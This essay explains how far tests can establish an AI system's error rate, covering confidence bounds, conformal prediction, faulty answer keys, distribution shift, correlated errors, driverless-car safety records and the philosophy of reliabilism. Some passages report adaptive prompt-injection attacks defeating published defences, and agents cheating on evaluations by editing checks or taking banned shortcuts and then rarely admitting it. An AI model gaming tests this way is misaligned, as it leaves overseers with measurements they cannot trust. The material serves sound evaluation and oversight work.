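### From a count of errors to a bound

The simplest case is a test with no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent cases without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a flawless test, set this chance to 5%:

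$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if a model makes no errors in n test cases, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred cases without an error therefore put the rate below about 3%, and a thousand put it below 0.3%. Showing that a model is wrong less than once in a million cases requires about 3 million cases without an error. A specialist who labelled one case a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need 17 years to label them all. A test that allowed one error would need about 4.7 million cases.

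The 95% means that if many hospitals tested many models this way, the limits they computed would be correct at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular model's error rate has a 95% chance of being below its limit, because that chance also depends on how good the model was likely to be before anyone tested it.

If a model makes 3 errors in 1,000 cases, the best single estimate of its error rate is 0.3%, and an exact 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%. If the true error rate were 0.87%, a test of this size would have only a 2.5% chance of producing three or fewer errors. If it were 0.06%, the chance of three or more would also be 2.5%. Someone who needs only an upper limit can use a 5% chance in one tail instead of 2.5% in each, as the rule of three does, which gives a limit of about 0.77%.

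Many published error bars use a simpler formula that works well only for large tests:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured error rate. For 3 errors in 1,000 it gives an interval from −0.04% to 0.64%, which includes impossible negative rates and stops well short of 0.87%. For a flawless test it gives an interval of zero width, as though the test had proved the model perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests and found that with 100 cases, these "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a different approximation, or a Bayesian method. Both are easy to compute with standard software. They regard the exact interval as valid but wider than necessary.

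The choice of method matters more for very small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) includes simulated tests with 15 cases. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the test results, contained the true rate 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson's intervals.

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. Ten scans from each of 100 patients aren't 1,000 independent cases, because a model that misreads one of a patient's scans may well misread the others. In the worst case, the model gets either all or none of each patient's scans right. The test then has only 100 independent cases, and if the model makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters also fails on small tests.

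### Conformal prediction

An error rate is the same for all of a model's answers. *Conformal prediction* gives a list of possible answers for each case, and people can choose how often the list should contain the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the method for any model that assigns a probability or other score to each possible answer.

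Suppose a model lists the possible diagnoses for a spot on a scan, which could be benign, cancer or an infection. A hospital wants the list to include the right answer at least 80% of the time. It takes nine cases with known answers that the model hasn't seen.

1. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the nine scores. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
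3. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the target, rounding up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 is 8, so take the eighth smallest score, 0.60.
4. For a new case, list every answer that would score 0.60 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.40.

If the model gives 95% to benign, 4% to cancer and 1% to infection, the list contains only "benign". If it gives 55%, 42% and 3%, the list contains "benign" and "cancer", and the doctor knows that the model hasn't ruled out cancer.

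The guarantee holds because the nine old cases and the new one come from the same population, so the new one's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. Its right answer is on the list if its score is among the eight lowest, and the chance of that is 8 in 10.

This argument does not depend on how good the model is, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the guarantee with no assumptions about the model or the form of the data. A poor model's lists still contain the right answer often enough, but they are long and so less useful. If the hospital asked for 95% with fewer than 19 known cases, the method would list every possible answer.

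The 80% is an average over cases and doesn't apply to each patient separately. Suppose a hospital sets the target at 90%, and 10% of its patients have a rare condition. The list could contain the right answer for 95% of the other patients and only 45% of those with the condition, and the average would still be 90%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard method met its overall target for a language model's statements about inventions and landmarks but didn't do equally well in the two categories.

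A hospital can calibrate the method separately for each group it cares about, if it has enough known cases from each. But it can't keep dividing patients into smaller groups until the guarantee applies to one person. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees for an individual are impossible without assumptions about the population. No two scans are exactly alike, so without such assumptions the results for other scans can't establish how well the method will do on a particular scan.

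The average is also taken over the different sets of known cases the hospital could have used, so the rate for any one set may be higher or lower. With only nine known cases, there is about a 7% chance that the lists will contain the right answer less than 60% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 500, which makes such a large shortfall extremely unlikely.

### How these guarantees differ from a proof

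| | Confidence bound | Conformal prediction | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people assume | random, independent cases and correct labels | known and new cases from the same population, and correct labels | true axioms and a sound checker |
| What they can conclude | the error rate is below a limit, with 95% confidence | the list contains the right answer in at least 80% of cases on average | the formal statement is true in every case it covers |
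| What one counterexample means | little, unless the limit is zero | little, because up to 20% of lists may miss | an axiom, the checker or the reading of the statement is wrong |

If a test puts a model's error rate below 0.3%, the model could still make up to about 3,000 mistakes in a million uses, so one mistake doesn't contradict the result. But several checkers have accepted a proof that every whole number above 5,040 satisfies Robin's inequality, so if someone found a single exception, people would have to work out which of their assumptions had failed.

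A confidence bound can also be wrong when nobody has made a mistake. The method allows for a misleading sample up to 5% of the time, and the people who draw one can't tell from the test alone.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these calculations assume the answer key is correct, but the people who write answer keys also make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists in each field supplied the problems and solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

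GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several of these answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each time, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Its only failure was on a problem that no model solved and whose wording involved some wordplay.

One error in 50 gives an exact 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 10.7%, so the test can't distinguish an excellent model from one that fails one problem in ten. The interval also assumes a random sample, but the organizers invited specialists they knew and asked for problems with answers that are easy to verify, so the result may not hold for theoretical physics in general. Chandra and colleagues also ran each system only once.

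Faulty questions, answer keys and grading programs can make a model's measured error rate too high. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine answers marked wrong on six well-known tests. On the three tests with questions from public sources, the physicists blamed the question, the key or the grading program in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in the other four. In one case the key gave a rope's tension as $\sqrt{6}P/18$ and the model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

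Some of the corrected scores need careful interpretation, however. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The physicists had examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. Removing 86 questions that a model always fails would by itself raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%. The model's score also rose on CMT-Benchmark, a test on the physics of materials, from 61.0% to 87.2%. This result is better evidence because the physicists repaired most of the faulty questions and kept 49 of the 50 questions in the test.

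The more accurate the model, the more accurate the answer key has to be. Suppose a model is wrong in 0.1% of cases and the key in 1%, and the two are rarely wrong together. The measured error rate will be about 1.1%, and most of the apparent errors will be mistakes in the key. A hospital whose labels are wrong in 1% of cases therefore can't use them to show that a model is wrong in fewer than 0.1%.

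Checking only the cases where the model and the key disagree can understate the model's error rate, because it misses cases where both are wrong. These may be common if the model learned from the same people who wrote the key. Suppose the two disagree on 30 of 1,000 cases, and experts find that the model was wrong in 10 of them. The experts should also examine a random sample of the 970 cases where the two agree. If they examine 300 and find no mistakes, then by the rule of three, the model and the key are probably both wrong in no more than about 1% of the 970, or roughly 10 cases. The model was therefore wrong in at least 10 of the 1,000 cases and probably in no more than about 20.

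## Judging whether a measured error rate will hold in use

A well-run test gives a valid error rate for one system on one population of cases. People then use the system on other cases, update it, and sometimes use it where others have a reason to fool it. Any of these can make the error rate in use much higher than the measured one. A bigger test of the same kind doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise error rate for the original system and cases.

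### When the cases change

Suppose a scan model is wrong on 1% of adults' scans and 10% of children's, and 5% of the test scans come from children. The measured error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. A children's clinic then installs the model, and 80% of its scans come from children. Its error rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.2%, although the model is the same. In general, if group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the cases and the model's error rate in that group is $e_g$, then

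$$\text{error rate} = \sum_g w_g\, e_g$$

This is the mildest form of distribution shift, because only each group's share has changed. A clinic that knows the error rate for each group can put its own shares into the formula. If the error rates within the groups also change, perhaps because the clinic uses a different scanner, the clinic has to test the model again.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi service, has had different crash rates relative to human drivers in different cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied Waymo in four cities and found that its crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco (Carrier Management, 2026). Someone judging by Phoenix alone would have expected the cars to crash about a quarter as often as people, but in San Francisco they crashed about two thirds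 as often. The cities' streets may explain the gap, but the human drivers and the mix of software versions also differed.

Some conditions are missing from the record. Waymo's cities get little snow, so its results can't show how the cars would perform in a blizzard. Heavy rain has already caused problems. According to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods.

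Even when conditions stay the same, an average can also hide a group of cases in which a system does worse. Waymo reports that, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction is 97% for crashes involving no other vehicle or person, but 48% for crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count ignores fault, so it includes crashes in which someone drove into a Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study that found automated cars safer than human drivers in most situations but about five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk.

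Testers can get a more reliable error rate for each group that matters by naming the groups before testing and drawing enough cases from each. If a random test of 1,000 scans includes only 20 from children and the model gets all 20 right, its error rate on children could still be about 14%.

### When someone chooses the inputs

A bank's fraud model that was wrong on only 1% of last year's payments may be wrong more often this year, because fraudsters try different things and repeat whatever works. This year's fraud will therefore be concentrated in the cases the model gets wrong.

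Nasr, Carlini and colleagues measured this effect for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) by testing 12 defences against prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers' figures may have been accurate for the attacks they tried, but a real attacker can try others.

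People who expect their system to be attacked should therefore pay skilled attackers to look for failures, and give them plenty of time and full knowledge of the system. Finding no failures is reassuring, but it doesn't give a confidence bound on the error rate, because these attempts aren't a random sample of what later attackers will do.

### When the model has seen the test, or cheats on it

A model can answer a test question correctly because the question and its answer were in its training data. Suppose a model's error rate on new questions is 20%, but it has memorized the correct answers to half of the test. Its measured error rate will be 10%.

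In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam looked for signs of such memory in a popular test of software repair. They gave models a description of a fault and asked which file contained it, without showing them the program's files. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time on the test's own problems and up to 53% of the time on problems from projects outside it. Memory is the obvious explanation for the gap, though other causes, such as how famous the projects are, may account for some of it.

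An agent (a model that can use tools) can also look up answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it wouldn't have in real use. Testers can reduce both problems by writing new questions, keeping them private and controlling what the agent can access.

Even on new questions, a model may have learned to satisfy the test instead of doing the task. For example, an agent that must repair a program until it passes some checks could edit the checks instead. Training can encourage this, as it did with the model that learned to trick a proof verifier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of five leading models, and all five took shortcuts the rules banned, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

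Cheating can make the measured error rate too low, because a successful cheat counts as a pass. Suppose an agent passes 90 of 100 tasks but cheats on 40 of those 90. It has done only 50 tasks properly, so if the shortcut doesn't exist in real use, its error rate there could be 50% instead of 10%.

Detecting cheating requires examining what the agent did as well as its final answer. AISI used another language model to read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning. Because this monitor may miss some cheating, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds. Asking the agent is no substitute for reading the record. The Next Web reports that when AISI questioned the five models afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

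### Errors that occur together

An error rate gives the expected number of mistakes but not how they are spread. Suppose 10,000 clinics each receive a scan with the same unusual shadow. If each clinic has its own doctor, with an independent 1% chance of misreading it, about 100 clinics will get it wrong, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If they all use one model that has a 1% chance of misreading this kind of shadow, the expected number is also 100, but there is a 99% chance that no clinic gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do.

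The shared mistake is worse because ten thousand wrong readings at once may overwhelm the hospitals that have to treat the patients later, and a patient who seeks a second opinion will get the same wrong answer at the next clinic. But once somebody notices the mistake, one repair can fix it everywhere, whereas 100 doctors would have to be corrected one by one.

Different models often make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from a different model may not catch an error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among three wrong answers would give 33%. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from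 different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern on 568 forecasting questions, where the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together).

Suppose a hospital accepts a diagnosis only if two models agree on it. There are four possible diagnoses, and each model is wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases, and in a third of those they choose the same wrong diagnosis. The hospital then accepts a wrong diagnosis about once in 30,000 cases. Now suppose that the second model is wrong in half of the cases that the first gets wrong, and that they choose the same wrong diagnosis 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' data. The rate of accepted errors is

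$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.003$$

or about 1 in 333, which is 90 times as high.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can seem to share too many errors because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are hard, and two models each have an independent 50% chance of failing each hard one but never fail an easy one. Each has an error rate of 5%, so anyone who ignored difficulty would expect both to fail on 2.5 questions, but they will both fail on about 25. This overlap doesn't by itself show that the models have the same flaw. It is still a problem for the hospital, whatever its cause, because the hospital needs the second model to be right when the first is wrong.

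Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading answers marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. A hospital that uses AI to label its test cases should have people label a random sample of them too.

The effects can build up across a job market. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit, and careful human recruiters would have turned them down too. But if the models wrongly marked someone down for the same reason, applying to more firms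 would not have helped much.

### The limits of testing

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before the current AI models. An aircraft's control software may need to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test for this. If the failure rate is constant, the average time to a failure is

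$$\frac{10 \text{ hours}}{10^{-9}} = 10^{10} \text{ hours}$$

or about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate.

Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, 98% of inputs failed after the first fix and fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding just the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

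The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong. But confirming that two versions fail together less than once in a billion flights would take as long as testing a single program to that standard. Experiments with separately written programs gave little reason to assume independence without testing it.

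Testing takes much less time for a system that receives few inputs in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program gets one input a day and a tester can run ten a second, reaching the same target takes about 16 months. Many AI models can process test cases this fast, but testing is usually limited by the need for someone to know the right answer to each.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and people had no earlier reason to think one failure rate likelier than another. The probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is then

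$$\int_0^\infty t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the unknown failure rate. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. For the chance of failure in the next 10 hours to be one in a billion, the system must already have run for about 10 billion hours. The only escape is to have strong evidence from somewhere other than testing, such as a proof about a simple design.

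Showing that a system is bad is much easier than showing that it is good. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. A few thousand miles of testing would be enough to reject such a system, while approving a very good one could take hundreds of millions.

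### How many miles would prove a car safe?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people less often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If cars have that death rate, each mile has a chance $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ of a death, and the chance of $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives

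$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

If self-driving cars drove about 275 million miles without causing a death, that would be fairly good evidence that their fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers, who would be expected to cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

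The figure is a minimum, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would need to travel 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. The human rate has changed little. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, estimates that it was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 and 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026. The 2026 rate would raise the minimum to about 303 million miles.

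### What the driverless record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of all human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways and adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. An IIHS study provides further evidence, as does an analysis of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results of the claims analysis.

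| Who did the study | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | human drivers in the same areas | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury |
| IIHS | about 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 222 billion human miles in the same places and years | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police, 81% fewer with injuries |
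| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | insured human drivers | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer bodily injury claims |

Waymo has an interest in the outcome, but its crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Its main adjustment assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

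Zipper (2026) argued in January, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that the question was still open. The IIHS study came out six months later, and the evidence on crashes and injuries in these cities is now strong. In the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

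The results for individual cities are less settled. IIHS found a smaller advantage over human drivers in San Francisco than in Phoenix, whereas Waymo's figures show a larger one for injury crashes (90% fewer in San Francisco, 71% fewer in Phoenix). In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample, while Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. These studies don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different periods, but one city's percentage is not a reliable way to predict another's.

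The cars have not yet been shown to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to tell, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Its total is close to the minimum of 275 million miles, but that minimum assumes no deaths and is based on a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads. If human drivers on Waymo's streets killed people half as often as the national average, the minimum would be about 550 million miles.

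Indirect evidence suggests that the death rate is lower too. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. A system with these results is unlikely to kill people as often as human drivers do. But a rare fault that caused few minor crashes and several deadly ones would hardly affect the injury figures, and the simulations include only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have.

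### Auditing after release

Harkey also warned that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. An organization that uses a model can do its own monitoring by checking a random sample of outputs. If a hospital audits 300 random outputs a month and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the month's error rate was below about 1%.

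The sample has to come from all the outputs, including those that nobody complained about, and the auditors should reach their own answers before they see the model's. A 1% limit still allows up to about 500 wrong readings a month if the model reads 50,000 scans. Twelve months of audits with no errors found put the average rate for the year below about 0.08%, but only if the hospital used the same system throughout.

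One error in an audit isn't necessarily a sign of trouble, because about a quarter of monthly audits will find at least one if the true error rate is 0.1%. The hospital could investigate only when an audit finds two or more. At a 0.1% error rate, this would cause a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the rate rose to 1%, each audit would have an 80% chance of triggering an investigation.

For some scans, the hospital finds out only months later whether the model was right, so it should also watch for quicker signs of distribution shift. It can track patients' ages, the types of scanner and the share of scans that the model labels "tumour". A sudden change in any of these is a reason to audit more cases immediately, though it doesn't prove that the model is making more mistakes.

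After an update, the hospital can't add the new version's clean months to the old version's, because the new version may fail on cases the old one got right, even if it is better on average. The same is true after a change to the model's instructions or to the software around it.

The hospital can still use the old version's error rate to estimate the new one's, by running both versions on the same recent scans and looking at where they differ. Suppose the old version has an error rate of 2% on scans like these, and the two versions give different answers on 200 of 10,000. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ, so its error rate is at most 4%. Experts can then narrow the estimate by examining just the 200 scans where the versions differ. Each answer is either "tumour" or "no tumour", so exactly one version is right on each of these scans. If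 the new version is right on 130 and the old one on 70, the new version makes 60 fewer mistakes in 10,000, and its error rate is about 1.4%.

This comparison is reliable only if the old error rate was correct and the developers didn't train the new version on those scans. The hospital should therefore also test the new version on fresh cases, including some from each group it cares about, and audit more outputs than usual for the first few weeks. It should keep the old version available in case it has to switch back. If another company runs the model, the contract should require notice before updates.

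Waymo's record combines many software versions, and at least a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026. Most versions have too few miles to judge separately. The combined record is good evidence that Waymo's process for approving new versions has worked so far, but a serious fault in the latest version could take millions of miles to appear in the crash figures. Waymo therefore tests each version against safety requirements before releasing it.

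## Deciding whether a correct answer is enough

Someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a human driver can go by the crash records, but someone hit by a Waymo will want to know why it didn't stop, which a crash rate can't explain. These two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the figures are enough. Philosophers disagree in a similar way about whether people can justifiably believe an answer they don't understand. Their debate began in the 1970s with a proof that was too long to read, and it now extends to learned models. Critics of such answers complain that they might be wrong, and that even a right answer can leave out something people need. They often don't separate these complaints, but more evidence that an answer is right addresses only the first.

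### Reliability without understanding

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguished two degrees of opacity. A gearbox is opaque to a driver who doesn't know how it works, but the driver can learn or ask a mechanic. Some computations have so many steps that no person could ever follow them all, and Humphreys called these *essentially opaque*. Slowing a computer down until people could read every step would defeat the purpose of using one. For this reason, Humphreys had concluded in 2004 that computational science must "abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" (quoted in Durán 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*).

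If people had to follow every step to be justified in believing a result, they could justifiably believe little of what simulations and trained networks produce. *Grounds for trust* avoids this conclusion by adopting *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas one lucky cup from a bad machine is a poor guide to the next. The owner can rely on the good machine without knowing what happens inside it.

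Medicine has long used treatments before understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and patients had good reason to take it all along.

Goldman's version has a drawback for anyone who has to make a decision. It requires the process to be reliable, but it doesn't require anyone to have evidence of this. Two hospitals with the same good model would be equally justified in believing its readings, even if one had tested it and the other had picked it from a catalogue. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who wrote *Grounds for trust*, therefore proposed *computational reliabilism*. On this view, people who call a method reliable must give reasons for thinking so. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

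- Verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis tests whether models with different designs agree. One team, for example, simulated an epidemic in Italy with two programs. One program followed individual people, and the other followed whole populations and the travel between them.
- A method's history shows where it has worked and where it has failed.
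- Experts can judge whether a program suits its task. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source on its own, because an expert's view may be idiosyncratic.

People can collect most of this evidence without following what happens inside the program. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the approach to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types: the program's technical performance, its connection to established science, and its reception among people who debate the results and try to replicate them. Durán offers no formula for weighing the types against each other, and *Grounds for trust* leaves open where the chain of reasons ends. A hospital could sensibly end it with a test that it ran itself on new cases.

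### When a good score is not enough

Durán uses a notorious example to show that technical performance can't justify a belief by itself. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's AUC was 0.954, which is the chance that it rates a random photo from the second group as more "criminal" than a random photo from the first. (Durán treats this, not quite correctly, as being right 95% of the time.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%. The original network had evidently picked up some real difference between the two sets of photos, and they announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

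Durán objects that criminality is a social category, which depends on a society's laws and how people interpret them. Nothing in the program connected faces with those laws or interpretations. Looking inside the network would not have helped, because it would have shown only which facial measurements produced the score.

Reliabilists can accept this objection, because the network was reliable only at telling two collections of photos apart. Suppose it were right about 95% of the people in each group, and the police used it in a town where 1% of people had convictions. Out of 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. Better testing would reveal this mistake, which comes from ignoring how few people in the town have convictions. But even if nine out of ten flags were right, the police would not be justified in treating a stranger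 as a criminal because of the shape of their mouth, and no test of accuracy can address that problem.

Humphreys also objected that an error rate counts a trivial mistake and a catastrophic one equally. In his view, a single grave error can be a reason to stop calling a program reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself soon after launch. Its guidance software reused code that had worked on Ariane 4, but on this flight the code tried to store a figure for horizontal speed that was above 32,767, the most the space could hold.

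Durán replies that people should find out why an error happened before they change their view of the program. If a random glitch caused it, they were unlucky, and the program may be as reliable as they thought. If the error returns when they run the same case again, it is probably systematic, and they should look for a weakness in their original evidence. With Ariane 5, the weakness was that the good flight record came from a different rocket.

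Running a case twice is a weak test of a trained network because the network will often repeat a mistake exactly. Trying many similar cases would reveal more. Humphreys is also right that an error rate is a poor guide when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose one scan model makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and each mistake leads to a repeat scan. Another makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, but it leads to a needless operation that does 100 times as much harm as a repeat scan. The second model does ten times as much harm overall, even though its error rate is a tenth of the first's. Counting the harm as well as the mistakes fixes this problem, and people can do it without understanding either model.

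### Answering to the people affected

Using a reliable model can still be morally unjustified. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* grants that machine learning may be a source of knowledge, and suggests that people who use it generally assume, without saying so, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But the paper argues that reliability alone doesn't morally justify using a model, so in high-stakes cases people need to put a "wrapper" of robust human processes around its output.

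In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) explains why such processes need people who can answer for the result. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work they lack the expertise to check. On a widely held view, they can do this responsibly only because their colleagues are accountable. A faulty thermometer can disappoint the people who rely on it, but it can't betray them as a colleague who fakes data does. Scientists can still rely on instruments responsibly as long as somebody understands and vouches for them, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. But nobody fully understands an essentially opaque model, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it.

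Koskinen's example of what can go wrong is a small, brightly coloured patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. Even after the discovery, it wasn't entirely clear why the patch worked. An engineer who had vouched for one of these classifiers the day before the discovery would have done so without knowing about this weakness.

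Accountable people can cover much of this gap. A company can answer for the cases it chose to test, the limits it announced, the threshold it set to balance missed tumours against false alarms, and how quickly it responds to complaints. It can't honestly vouch for how the model will handle kinds of cases nobody thought to test, but it can promise to compensate people if the model fails.

Koskinen does not object to opaque models that only suggest ideas for people to test. For example, BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical data, picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Doctors could then test the drug in trials on patients, so the drug's value didn't depend on how the system had found it.

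Someone who wants to challenge a decision about themselves has no such trial to rely on. Durán describes a patient called Kathryn, whom the NarxCare program wrongly flagged as a drug user who shops around for prescriptions because it had counted her pets' medicines, which also appeared under her name. Kathryn would have had no way to show that she was an exception if doctors had told her only that the program had flagged her and was rarely wrong. Learning that the flag came from her large number of prescriptions would have allowed her to clear up the mistake quickly.

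This is the main argument for *interpretable models*, which are simple enough for people to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use them instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. LIME, a popular tool for producing such explanations, fits a simple model to an opaque model's behaviour around one case. It might list sneezing and a headache as counting towards a diagnosis of flu, and a lack of fatigue as counting against it. Koskinen points out that nobody can guarantee that such an explanation matches how the opaque model reached its answer.

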